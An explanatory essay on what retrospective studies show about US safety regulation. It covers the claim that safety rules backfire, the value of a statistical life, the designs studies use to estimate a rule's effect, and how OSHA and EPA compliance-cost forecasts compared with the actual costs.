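# What retrospective studies of safety regulation show about long-run costs and benefits

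## The claim that safety rules backfire, and how it can be tested

Safety regulation is the set of government rules meant to reduce death, injury and illness from work, vehicles, medicines, chemicals and other hazards. Much of the American system dates from around 1970, and four federal agencies recur in studies of its effectiveness. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, founded in 1970) sets and enforces workplace rules, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 1966) sets vehicle safety standards. The older Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can be sold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1970) regulates pollution and chemicals.

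Early supporters expected a lot from the new agencies. William Steiger, a congressman who co-sponsored the law that created OSHA, predicted that workplace injuries would fall by about half by 1980, but this did not happen. Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley recount in *Health and Safety Regulation* (1994) that supporters were soon demanding more from the agencies, while critics complained that the benefits were small for the money. Some critics also claimed that safety rules make people less safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that seat belts encourage reckless driving, an argument he recalls in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes a similar claim about regulating artificial intelligence.

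### Three different claims

Someone who says a safety rule backfired may mean that it left people less safe, that it changed nothing, or that it worked but cost more than it was worth. Only the first is properly called backfiring. A rule that has no effect or costs too much has failed, but people would not necessarily have been safer without it.

The claims of harm and of no effect have a classic form, which the economist Albert Hirschman set out in the lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) and then in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. According to what he called the perversity thesis, an attempt to improve something makes that very thing worse. According to the futility thesis, the attempt leaves it as it was. Hirschman noted that a critic can hardly argue both at once, so different critics tend to make them. He also described a milder objection, that a reform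 is feasible and even desirable but costs too much, and thought it less persuasive to most people because it calls for a difficult comparison of unlike things. (The third thesis in his scheme, jeopardy, is a special case in which the cost is damage to some earlier reform.)

Hirschman traced the perversity thesis through two centuries of argument against the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state. He thought perverse effects were much rarer than claims of them. He wrote that compulsory seat belts might make some drivers less careful but were quite unlikely to increase deaths overall, and that policymakers who repeatedly revise their rules have a good chance of noticing and correcting a perverse effect. He based this view on plausibility and examples rather than a count of policies. He did check the record of a 1936 land reform in Colombia, which local accounts said had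 led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help, and found that the law also had useful results. Three decades after Hirschman's book, *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) comes to a similar view. It argues that the evidence sometimes supports claims of perversity and futility, but that people often make them without evidence and they should be tested.

Any test needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would die in some type of accident without a rule. If 1,050 die with the rule in force, it has backfired. If 1,000 die, it has changed nothing. If 900 die, it works, and the only open question is whether it is worth its cost. Researchers can't observe the figure of 1,000, so they have to estimate it, and much of the disagreement about safety rules is over that estimate.

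To confirm that a safety rule backfired, a study has to find more deaths or injuries than there would have been without the rule. It has to count everyone the rule affects, including people to whom the rule shifted a danger. Evidence that some people responded by taking more risks is not enough. If a rule would save 100 lives had driving not changed, but more careless driving causes 30 deaths, the rule still saves 70 lives overall and has not backfired.

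A small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant effect" supports the claim that a rule changed nothing only if the estimate is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. To test the claim that a rule costs too much, researchers need to measure both the money spent and the harm prevented, and put a monetary value on that harm.

Another complaint, that a rule fell short of its promise, fits none of the three claims. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), concluded that health and safety regulations had largely failed to achieve what their supporters first promised, and that many of the promises were infeasible. They judged the rules against ex ante estimates, which are forecasts of a rule's costs or benefits made before it takes effect. A retrospective (or ex post) study measures what the rule cost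 or changed afterwards. In the example above, advocates who forecast 800 deaths would be disappointed with 900, but the rule would still have saved 100 lives a year.

### How a rule could make people less safe

Critics have proposed four main routes.

- **Offsetting behaviour:** people take extra risks because a safety measure protects them, as when a driver with a seat belt goes faster.
- **Delay:** a rule that holds back a useful product, such as a new drug, leaves people exposed in the meantime to harm that the product would have prevented.
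- **Risk transfer:** a rule reduces one danger while increasing another, or moves the danger to other people, as when fuel economy rules encourage carmakers to build smaller cars that protect people less well in a crash.
- **Lower incomes:** the cost of a rule leaves people with less money, and so with less to spend on their own health and safety.

Showing that one of these mechanisms operates is usually easier than showing that a rule backfired overall. After the attacks of September 2001, stricter airport security made flying less convenient, and some travellers drove instead. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated that this led to 129 additional deaths in the last quarter of 2002. *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States* (Broughel and Chambers, 2021) cites this estimate as an example of regulation raising mortality. But whether the security rules backfired also depends on how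 many deaths from terrorism they prevented, which is much harder to estimate.

### Putting costs and lives on one scale

Compliance cost is what regulated firms spend to meet a rule. Net benefit is the money value of a rule's benefits minus all its costs, which can include government spending on enforcement and losses to consumers as well as compliance costs. For most safety rules, the main benefit is fewer deaths, so calculating net benefit requires a money value for preventing a death.

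Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk, not from a price at which anyone would agree to die. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by some danger, removing it would prevent one death on average, though nobody could say whose. If each person would pay $14.20 to remove the danger, the value of one statistical life is the group's total, $14.2 million.

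The evidence comes largely from wages. Viscusi and Gayer reported that workers in jobs of average risk received about $600 a year extra for an additional one-in-10,000 annual chance of dying at work. Ten thousand such workers would together receive an extra $6 million a year, and on average one more of them would die. The method depends on workers knowing the risks they run, so it is less reliable for hazards such as slow-acting chemicals.

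The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current figure of $14.2 million, for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million, which it has since adjusted for prices and real incomes. Until 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the same department, used no more than $650,000, so a rule costing $1 million per life saved would have failed a test that it would easily pass today.

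Suppose the rule that prevents 100 deaths a year costs $1 billion a year. The table shows its net benefit if the forecasts of cost and lives saved are both correct, and if one or both are double the actual figures.

| Outcome | Annual cost | Deaths avoided | Value of deaths avoided | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As forecast | $1,000 million | 100 | $1,420 million | +$420 million |
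| Half the cost, half the lives | $500 million | 50 | $710 million | +$210 million |
| Half the cost, all the lives | $500 million | 100 | $1,420 million | +$920 million |
| All the cost, half the lives | $1,000 million | 50 | $710 million | −$290 million |

If the rule costs half as much as forecast and saves half as many lives, its net benefit is also halved, but it still costs $10 million per death avoided and is still worthwhile. That conclusion changes only when the benefit falls short of the forecast and the cost does not. A critic who shows that a rule saved half as many lives as promised and a defender who shows that it cost half as much as industry feared may therefore both be right, without either settling whether the rule was worthwhile.

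Officials do not always weigh a rule's full costs against its benefits. A 1981 executive order told US agencies to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, as far as the law allowed. In many cases the law did not allow it. The Supreme Court read OSHA's founding statute as barring the agency from basing its standards on a cost-benefit test, and the Clean Air Act bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets limits for common air pollutants. Some rules that fail a cost-benefit test are therefore consistent with what Congress asked for.

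The government has also recently changed its official instructions for these forecasts, a White House document called Circular A-4. In February 2025 it rescinded the 2023 version and went back to the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In January 2026, Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA would stop putting a money value on health gains when it sets air pollution limits. Two months later, officials were claiming savings of more than $1.3 trillion from ending greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that this figure leaves out every benefit of the standards. It therefore doesn't measure net benefit, and by one of the EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions.

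### When cost itself becomes a danger

An expensive enough rule could kill more people than it saves by lowering incomes, because people with less income spend less on health and safety. If people value a statistical life at $10 million, they will keep buying health and safety until the last $10 million they spend saves one life. Cutting that spending by $10 million therefore causes one death. But people who lose income also cut back on other things. If only a tenth of each lost dollar comes out of health and safety spending, a $100 million loss of income causes one death. The income loss that causes one death is thus the value of a statistical life divided by the share of an extra dollar that people spend on health and safety.

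Estimates of this threshold have risen over time. Viscusi's *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994) put it at $30 million to $70 million per life saved. Broughel and Viscusi's *Death by Regulation* (2017) put it at $75.4 million to $123.2 million, and their later paper, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), has a midpoint of $108.5 million for 2019. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $10.9 million that year, so a rule had to cost roughly ten times that much per life saved before it backfired in this way.

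Broughel and Chambers give an example with the same round numbers as the rule in the table. At a threshold of $100 million per death, a cost of $1 billion causes 10 deaths, so a rule that prevents 100 deaths saves 90 people on balance. If its cost stayed at $1 billion, the rule would need to prevent 71 deaths a year to pass the net-benefit test, but it would backfire only if it prevented fewer than 10. Between those two numbers, the rule saves lives on balance, but critics can fairly say it costs too much.

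The threshold is uncertain. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of an OSHA rule on air contaminants because the cost might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. Congress's auditors objected that the link between income and mortality was only a correlation. Broughel and Viscusi concede part of this, since illness also makes people poorer, so they prefer the theoretical derivation above. The studies they review are mixed. One found that winning the lottery lowered Swedish players' chance of dying, while another found no evidence that wealth affected adult mortality. When Broughel and Viscusi applied their threshold to nine EPA air pollution rules, the central estimates implied that the rules reduced deaths on balance, but they thought the benefit figures were shaky enough that the rules might have increased deaths.

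### What "reliably" adds

The claim that safety rules *reliably* backfire is about how often they do so, and therefore about what to expect of the next rule. A single example can neither prove nor refute it. To support it, someone would have to choose a set of rules without knowing how they had turned out, then find that most of them left people less safe. A list of notorious failures does not meet that standard. A commenter replying to Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) made much the same point, saying that the failures would have to outnumber the successes or be more relevant to the case at hand.

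Even a claim about "most" rules needs care, because rules differ enormously in what they achieve for the money. Among EPA rules for drinking water, the estimates that Viscusi and Gayer list run from $600,000 per life saved, for a group of chemicals called trihalomethanes, to $274 billion for the herbicides atrazine and alachlor (both figures adjust for the years of life at stake). The typical rule can therefore raise risk even when the rules together lower it. In *Do Federal Regulations Reduce Mortality*, Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi took account of the deaths that regulatory costs might cause. They judged that a majority of 24 federal rules would probably raise the risk of death, but that the total risk fell, so the rules that saved lives must have saved more than were lost to all the others. Someone could cite the study for the backfire claim by counting rules, or against it by counting deaths.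 The study also depends on the income threshold, so it does not measure deaths after the fact.

Broughel and Chambers tried to use data on actual deaths to test whether regulation as a whole raises or lowers mortality. They accept that theory alone cannot settle the question and that earlier evidence was thin. Comparing US states between 1995 and 2014, they found that a 1 percent increase in the federal regulation binding on a state was associated with a rise of 0.53 to 1.35 percent in an index of mortality. This is the most direct support for a general backfire claim, but the index is an odd measure to use for testing it. It ranks states against one another, so a 1 percent rise in the index does not mean 1 percent more deaths. It covers 12 groups of mostly chronic conditions, such as heart disease and diabetes, which the two economists chose because of a plausible link to low income. It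 excludes road deaths and fatal accidents at work, so it would show no direct gain from a vehicle or workplace rule that prevented such deaths.

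## How a study works out what a rule changed

A trend in deaths can't show by itself whether a safety rule worked, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the rule. Yet arguments about a rule often start from a trend, either that deaths fell after the rule took effect or that they were already falling before it. For example, people on both sides of the argument over OSHA have read too much into the American workplace death rate.

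### The workplace death rate

Accidents killed 17.2 of every 100,000 American workers in 1972 and 7.7 in 1993, according to National Safety Council figures in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* cites a similar fall, from about 38 deaths a day in 1970 to 13 in 2010, and credits the agency and its partners with a "dramatic effect on workplace safety". Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mary Vogel on How the Worker Death Rate Was Cut by Eighty Percent* attributes the whole decline to "regulation and law enforcement".

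On the website Econlib in 2022, the economist David Henderson showed readers a graph of workplace fatalities from 1933 to 1993 and asked them to work out from it when OSHA began. His point was that they couldn't, and he hinted that rising incomes were the real cause of the fall in fatalities.

The longer series gives some support to each side. *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health* (Leeth 2012) reports a death rate of 37 per 100,000 in 1933, 18 in 1970 and 7.7 in 1993. The rate therefore fell 1.9 percent a year before 1970 and 3.6 percent a year afterward. (Leeth gives 2.2 and 3.5 percent, but he spread the earlier fall over 33 years instead of 37.) If the earlier pace had continued, the rate in 1993 would have been about 11.5.

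The death rate was falling long before OSHA existed, so OSHA can't have caused the whole decline. But the rate fell almost twice as fast afterwards, so the graph doesn't show that OSHA had no effect. Even a steady decline wouldn't show that, because the older causes of improvement might have run out and OSHA might have taken their place. One of Henderson's readers pointed out that computing power per dollar has risen along a fairly straight line for decades, even though the microchip contributed to the rise.

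The faster fall in work deaths after 1970 doesn't measure OSHA's effect because, as Leeth notes, state workers' compensation laws also changed, safety technology improved and workers moved into safer industries. A rough check is to compare road deaths, which OSHA inspections can do little about, with other accidental deaths at work. Road crashes made up 31 percent of work deaths in 1972 and 35 percent in 1993. Applying those shares to the death rates gives a fall of about half in road deaths per worker and 58 percent in all other accidental deaths. Deaths that OSHA could hardly affect therefore fell almost as much as the rest. But cars were also becoming safer in those years, so the fall in road deaths is an imperfect guide to how much other deaths would have fallen without OSHA.

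The shift of jobs out of manufacturing does not on its own explain the fall in the US workplace death rate between 1970 and 1990. The US Census Bureau's *Workers Killed or Disabled on the Job* gives 1970 death rates of 9 per 100,000 in manufacturing and 21 elsewhere, so moving workers out of factories would by itself have raised the national rate. By 1990 the rates were 5 and 9. However, jobs outside manufacturing include both farm and office work, and a shift from farms to offices could account for some of the drop from 21 to 9.

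The result also depends on whether a study uses the number of deaths or the death rate. The number of workplace deaths barely changed in the decades before OSHA, because the workforce grew as the risk to each worker fell. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* gives 14,500 deaths for 1933, and *Industrial Injuries and Their Consequences* (2021) gives 14,100 for 1965. A graph of deaths is therefore roughly flat until about 1970 and then drops, which makes OSHA look far more effective than a graph of the death rate does.

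Another problem with the claimed 80 percent cut in the workplace death rate is that part of it comes from a change in how deaths were counted. The claim compares 18 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1970 with 3.3 in 2013, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* takes its figures up to 1990 from the National Safety Council and its later ones from a new government census. For 1992, the council estimated 9,200 deaths and the census counted 6,083, even though only the census included murders at work.

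### Before and after

The simplest design compares outcomes after a rule with those just before it, and assumes they would have stayed the same without the rule. It is most convincing when a rule targets a single hazard and deaths from that hazard drop quickly. Deaths from dust fires and explosions in grain handling fell by nearly 60 percent after OSHA's 1987 standard, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The CDC reports that the death rate in coal mining roughly halved between 1966–1970 and 1971–1975, after a 1969 law set mandatory standards for all mines and greatly expanded inspectors' powers.

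A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else affecting deaths or injuries changed at the same time. This condition often fails because governments tend to act when conditions are unusually bad and might have improved anyway. Leeth notes that injuries in manufacturing rose from about 12 per million hours worked in 1963 to 15.2 in 1970, just before OSHA began. Earlier research had attributed the rise to the very tight labour market of the late 1960s, when firms relied on overtime and inexperienced staff. Injury rates stabilised once the economy cooled, but in a before-and-after comparison this would look like an effect of OSHA.

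Changes in record-keeping can make a rule look more or less effective than it was. In the early 1970s some employers stopped recording minor first-aid cases, which lowered the reported injury rate. In the late 1980s OSHA pressed firms to keep more accurate records, which probably raised the reported rate. A rule that improves reporting can therefore appear to increase injuries.

Researchers may disagree even about how much harm was occurring before a rule took effect. Sam Batkins, a critic of regulation writing for the Cato Institute, describes an OSHA rule on electrical work that the agency expected to prevent 97 of 235 deaths a year. Two researchers, Seong and Mendeloff, counted only 135 deaths a year, so to prevent 97 the rule would have had to eliminate 72 percent of them. They saw no significant drop until seven years after the rule took effect.

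### Comparing places, cutoffs and lotteries

Studies can better estimate what would have happened without the rule by looking at people it didn't cover. If one state adopts a rule on digging trenches and its neighbour doesn't, for example, a study can look at trench workers in the neighbouring state.

| Deaths per 100,000 construction workers | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State with the rule | 10 | 6 | −4 |
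| State without the rule | 8 | 6 | −2 |

Suppose deaths per 100,000 workers fall from 10 to 6 in a state that adopts a rule, and from 8 to 6 in a state that doesn't. Comparing the first state before and after the rule suggests that the rule prevented 4 deaths per 100,000 workers. Comparing the two states only afterward suggests that it prevented none. If deaths would have fallen by 2 in both states anyway, the rule prevented the other 2. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that without the rule, both states' rates would have changed by the same amount. If they would have changed by the same percentage instead, the first state's rate would have fallen by a quarter, to 7.5, and the rule prevented only 1.5 deaths per 100,000 workers.

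Researchers can check whether deaths in the two states followed similar trends before the rule. If the neighbour adopts the rule later, they can also check whether its deaths fall then, which would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The method still fails if a state adopted the rule because its employers were already becoming more careful, or if the rule also affects the neighbour. Michael Greenstone found that American counties under stricter air pollution rules lost about $75 billion of output in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties. If some of that production moved to the other counties, the country as a whole lost less.

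NHTSA uses the same logic on cars. When it required new cars to have a third brake light, mounted high in the middle of the rear, older cars without the light served as a comparison group. A brake light should not affect crashes other than rear impacts, so the agency compared the ratio of rear impacts to other crashes in newer and older cars, adjusting for the cars' age. In *Regulatory policy* (2013), the economist Randall Lutter reports that the lights reduced injuries and damage by less than 5 percent.

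Some rules apply only to firms above a certain size. If a rule covers firms with 50 or more workers, researchers can compare firms of 50 or 51 with firms of 48 or 49, which should otherwise be much alike. This requires weaker assumptions than comparing whole states, but it fails if firms stay at 49 to avoid the rule, or if another law starts to apply at the same size. It also measures the rule's effect only on firms near the cutoff, and the effect on a firm with 5,000 workers might be quite different.

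The strongest design is a lottery, in which chance decides who comes under a rule, as it has for some OSHA inspections. The two groups then differ only by luck and by the rule. But deaths are so rare that luck alone can produce a gap as large as a rule's effect. At an annual death rate of 3 per 100,000, about 30 in a million workers would die each year, and a rule that cut deaths by a third would reduce that to about 20. Even if the rule did nothing, two groups of that size would differ by 10 or more deaths about one year in five. Studies of lotteries therefore often have to rely on injuries, which are much more common.

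Lotteries may also be hard to arrange. Lutter considered randomly assigning some polluters to "placebo" controls that don't reduce pollution, but noted that this would conflict with the principle of protecting everyone equally and that firms would lobby for the placebo. A lottery's result also may not hold at full scale. Randomised trials of the third brake light led NHTSA to forecast a 33 percent reduction, many times what it later found on the road. Drivers may have paid more attention to the light while it was unusual. The lights also cost more than forecast, but their net benefit was still large.

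### Engineering estimates

Researchers can also skip the comparison and combine a device's measured effect with data on its use. Suppose seat belts cut the risk of dying in a crash by 40 percent, and 600 people died while wearing one. Without belts, 1,000 of the wearers would have died (600 ÷ 0.6), so belts saved 400 lives. If half of the wearers would have worn a belt without the law, the law saved 200.

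This calculation assumes that wearing belts does not change the number of crashes, so it cannot detect offsetting behaviour. If belted drivers took more risks and crashed more often, more of them would die, yet the estimate of lives saved would rise. Testing whether belts encourage dangerous driving requires one of the comparisons above.

Estimates for pollution rules involve a longer chain of models, from emissions to air quality to health, and depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the rule. In 1997 the EPA put the benefits of twenty years of the Clean Air Act at about $22 trillion, against costs of $523 billion. Lutter points out that the benefits roughly equalled the total wealth of American households. In the EPA's scenario without the Act, six American metropolitan areas would have had worse air than Bombay. The EPA also credited the Act with improvements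 that came from factory closures and the shift to services. The Act may well have been worth far more than it cost, but this study is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

### Which rules researchers have studied

Lutter examined how many federal rules had retrospective estimates of both their costs and their benefits. The White House budget office had cited a review of 61 rules that supposedly compared forecast and actual benefit-cost ratios. Lutter checked the underlying studies and found that most had not measured benefits. Studies of pesticide bans, the largest group, typically reported the extra cost per acre of farmland but not the effects on health.

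He found only five rules with estimates of costs and reasonable proxies for benefits, such as injuries avoided. All five came from NHTSA, and they covered bumpers, airbags, the third brake light, head restraints in light trucks and protection for occupants in a crash. He also searched the economics literature and asked federal economists for more examples, but this didn't change his conclusion.

Five vehicle rules are very weak evidence about whether safety regulation in general is worth its cost. The evidence on whether rules backfire is somewhat broader, because testing this requires only a rule's effect on deaths and injuries. NHTSA alone had completed 92 evaluations of costs or effectiveness since 1973.

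Researchers have not studied a random sample of rules. Vehicle rules get more attention partly because researchers can compare new cars with old ones and use police crash records. Lutter adds that the law lets NHTSA take cost-effectiveness into account, while several of the EPA's statutes restrict this. Under the drinking water law, the EPA can only keep a standard or tighten it, so it has little use for a study showing that a standard is too strict. Agency leaders also tend to reward analysis that helps them win current policy fights, which studies of old rules rarely do. This selection could bias the record either way, because agencies may avoid studying rules they suspect have failed, while outside critics may seek them out.

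Later work has added only a little to the evidence. The research institute Resources for the Future ran nine case studies of environmental rules, which included 22 comparisons of forecast and actual benefits. Batkins reports that the forecasts were at least 25 percent too high in ten cases, about right in six and too low in six. These studies extend the evidence well beyond vehicles, but Batkins estimates that scholars examine the actual effects of only two or three of the roughly 80 major rules issued each year. In *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* (2016), Wiener and Ribeiro still found only a handful of studies that checked forecasts against results, and warned that the samples in those studies might not be representative.

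Government reviews have produced less evidence about the effects of rules than the number of reviews suggests. *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy* (Lutter 2012) distinguishes a *review*, in which officials decide whether to keep or change a rule, from an *analysis*, which compares the rule's results with what would have happened without it. The Obama administration reviewed several hundred rules, often without measuring what the rules had done. One EPA plan for such reviews claimed savings of $278 million to $300 million from reconsidering a rule that the agency had only proposed.

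### Effects that are hard to count

Some benefits and costs would be missing even if researchers studied every rule. Many industrial diseases appear long after exposure to a hazard. A worker may fall ill decades later, in another job, with a disease that also has other causes. None of the national series of workplace deaths that the Office of Technology Assessment examined includes deaths from disease. Even when a disease is well known, how common it was before a rule can be uncertain. The Office of Technology Assessment states that crippling lung disease affected 20 percent of textile workers before OSHA's 1978 cotton dust standard. OSHA's head, David Michaels, put the figure at 12 percent in remarks reported by the trade magazine ISHN. Both put it at about 1 percent afterward.

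A rule's effect on rare disasters is hard to measure. Suppose a type of disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a rule halves it. The chance of a decade without one rises only from 82 to 90 percent, so ten quiet years are very weak evidence that the rule works. Researchers can look at near misses or smaller accidents instead, but they have to assume that whatever prevents small accidents also prevents large ones.

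Studies that miss slow diseases and rare disasters will usually understate a rule's benefits. Studies can also understate its costs, because a product that a company never developed leaves no sales figures or patients to follow. If a rule discourages a firm from working on a useful drug, researchers can only infer the loss, for example by comparing how many new drugs appear in countries with different rules.

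## Forecast and actual costs of compliance

Before a US agency issues a major rule, it publishes a forecast of what firms will have to spend to comply. Industry groups tend to think these forecasts are too low, while environmental groups tend to think they are too high. If industry is right, some rules that were expected to be worthwhile have cost more than they were worth. Researchers have compared a few dozen of the forecasts with what firms later spent and found errors in both directions, though total spending was more often below the forecast than above it.

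### Five limits on workplace exposure

In a 1995 study, the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of Congress, compared forecasts with outcomes for eight OSHA rules, five of which limited workers' exposure to a harmful substance. The table gives the figures for the industries it examined. The two amounts in each row are in the same year's dollars.

| Rule and industry | Exposure limit, before and after | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
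| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinyl chloride (1974), plastics plants | 500 to 1 part per million | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust (1978), textile mills | 1,000 to 200 micrograms per cubic metre (yarn making) | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead (1978), smelters of scrap lead | 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million by early 1994 |
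| Ethylene oxide (1984), hospitals | 50 to 1 part per million | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more |
| Formaldehyde (1987), metal foundries | 3 to 1 parts per million | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, can cause liver cancer. When OSHA proposed a new limit on workers' exposure, industry argued that it would threaten the survival of most plants. OSHA's own consultant forecast that compliance would cost $1 billion and also thought the limit was infeasible. OSHA went ahead and allowed up to seven years for the engineering work, but the plants complied within 18 months, for about a quarter of the forecast cost. They mostly used measures that OSHA had expected, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating production. Nobody had foreseen a new process called stripping, which reached the market within a year. It cut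 exposure and also improved PVC production.

Textile mills spent less than a third of what OSHA had forecast for its dust rule because they were already modernising. Foreign competition was pushing them to buy faster machines, which also gave off less dust. OSHA knew that mills might do this, but it based its forecast on fitting covers and ventilation to the old machines. After the rule, crippling lung disease fell from between 12 and 20 percent of workers to about 1 percent, a fall that the Office of Technology Assessment credits to the rule. But if the mills would have bought the same machines without the rule, part of the improvement in health was due to competition.

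Foundries use resins that give off formaldehyde. OSHA assumed they would install ventilation and enclose the sources of the fumes, but most of them switched to resins containing less formaldehyde. These resins were already on sale when OSHA wrote the rule, and the Office of Technology Assessment was puzzled that the forecast had not given them more weight. OSHA also erred in the other direction, because the foundries that did improve their ventilation paid considerably more for it than OSHA had predicted.

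OSHA predicted fairly accurately how hospitals would reduce exposure to ethylene oxide, which they use to sterilise equipment, and what each measure would cost. Hospitals spent slightly more in total than it had predicted, partly because about three-quarters of them cut exposure well below the legal limit. They did so because managers were still worried about the health risks of low doses and about future lawsuits, so much of the extra spending was arguably not a cost of the rule.

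The lead smelters, which mostly melt down old car batteries, spent far less than forecast because most of them never met the limit. OSHA had expected them to rebuild their plants or adopt new technology. But the only American smelter using the most promising new process went bankrupt, and the price of lead fell sharply after 1979. Smelters instead gave workers respirators, protective clothing and places to wash and change. OSHA largely tolerated this, and in the mid-1990s the air in most plants still exceeded even the old limit for lead. The amount of lead in workers' blood still fell markedly, helped by both the protective measures and EPA rules that reduced everyone's exposure to lead.

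The other three rules in the study give a less favourable picture of OSHA's forecasting. OSHA expected a rule on work platforms for tall buildings to save $1.7 million a year, but construction slumped, and the result was between a saving of $600,000 and a cost of $400,000. It expected another rule to save manufacturers about $182 million a year by allowing a faster method of operating power presses, but almost no one adopted the faster method because the rule's certification scheme failed. The Office of Technology Assessment couldn't find enough data to check the cost of the third rule, on grain dust.

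OSHA has to show that an industry can comply with a rule, and it may have to defend that finding in court. It therefore usually bases its forecasts on the cost of equipment that already exists, not on a best guess of what firms will spend. It correctly judged seven of the eight rules to be technically feasible, and for the eighth, on lead, the answer was unclear. But someone who treats its cost forecasts as predictions will often overestimate what firms spend.

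### Cheaper because it did less

Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total, to comply with a rule that will prevent 100 illnesses a year. If the plants find an equally effective method that costs $100,000 each, the total falls to $10 million and the rule still prevents 100 illnesses. But the total is also $10 million if half of the plants ignore the rule or were already clean. In either case, the rule prevents only about 50 illnesses, and the cost per illness prevented is the same as forecast.

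In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared forecast and actual costs for 25 rules, most of them from the EPA and OSHA and a few from California and other countries. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) applied the same standard to 47 federal rules in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*.

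| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 rules (1999): total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 25 rules (1999): cost per unit of pollution reduced | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 25 rules (1999): amount of pollution reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 47 rules (2005): cost | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 47 rules (2005): benefit | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| 47 rules (2005): benefit per dollar | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

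(The abstract of the 1999 paper says that total cost was too low for six rules, but the table and text of the paper give two.)

Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of total cost were too high much more often than too low. But for EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of cost per unit were too high six times and too low six times. These agencies overestimated total costs largely because they overestimated how much pollution or exposure their rules would remove. State and foreign governments overestimated unit costs more often, for six of seven rules.

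Whether OSHA overestimated the cost of the lead rule depends on how the estimate is scored. Harrington and colleagues classify the total cost as overestimated because smelters spent so little, while OMB classifies the cost as underestimated because the equipment OSHA wanted proved infeasible and would have cost more than OSHA thought. Both classifications are reasonable, but only OMB's shows that the rule did less than OSHA intended.

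The formaldehyde and cotton dust rules also look worse once benefits are included. OMB reports that OSHA overestimated the benefits of the formaldehyde rule at least tenfold, because it had overestimated the risk of cancer. Foundries paid half as much as forecast for at most a tenth of the benefit, so each dollar bought at most a fifth of the benefit OSHA had forecast. For cotton dust in textile mills, OMB reports that OSHA overestimated costs about fivefold and benefits more than fivefold. The *rate* of lung disease did fall greatly, but OSHA had greatly overestimated the number of workers exposed to the dust.

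An agency can also credit a rule with improvements that would have happened without it. In 2000 OSHA issued an ergonomics rule to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work, and forecast that it would reduce them from about 647,000 a year to 517,000 over ten years. Congress repealed the rule in 2001, but by 2003 the number had fallen to about 435,000. If the rule had stayed in force, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look very successful. The figures show that OSHA's forecast of what would happen without the rule was badly wrong. They don't show whether the rule would have reduced injuries further, so they don't support OMB's conclusion that it would probably have been counterproductive.

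### How strong the pattern is

OMB's tally is much stronger evidence that agencies overestimate benefits than that they overestimate costs. Four of its 16 overestimates of cost are for energy efficiency standards for appliances, and without those it has 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates. Leaving out the pesticide rules, by contrast, makes the overestimation of benefits more pronounced. Thirteen of the 47 rules restricted pesticides, and OMB scored the benefits of 12 of them as accurate because a ban by definition removes the pesticide. Lutter found that studies of such bans typically didn't measure the effect on health. For the other rules, OMB found 18 overestimates of benefits, six accurate forecasts and two underestimates.

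OSHA had the worst record on benefits, overestimating them for 11 of the 12 rules that OMB could score. For three of these, on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation, later research found no benefit. NHTSA overestimated benefits for five of its eight rules and underestimated them for two. OMB notes that a large error often doesn't change the decision, because a rule can do much less good than forecast and still be worth its cost.

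The results depend a good deal on which rules are included. OMB left out the vinyl chloride rule because the forecast was not OSHA's own, and it also left out state and foreign rules. Harrington and colleagues had included nine such cases in a later version of their study, and seven proved better value than forecast. But eight of the 25 rules in their 1999 paper used market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which were then rare, and the agencies overestimated the costs of seven of these. Harrington reviewed OMB's comparison in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and considered it problematic too.

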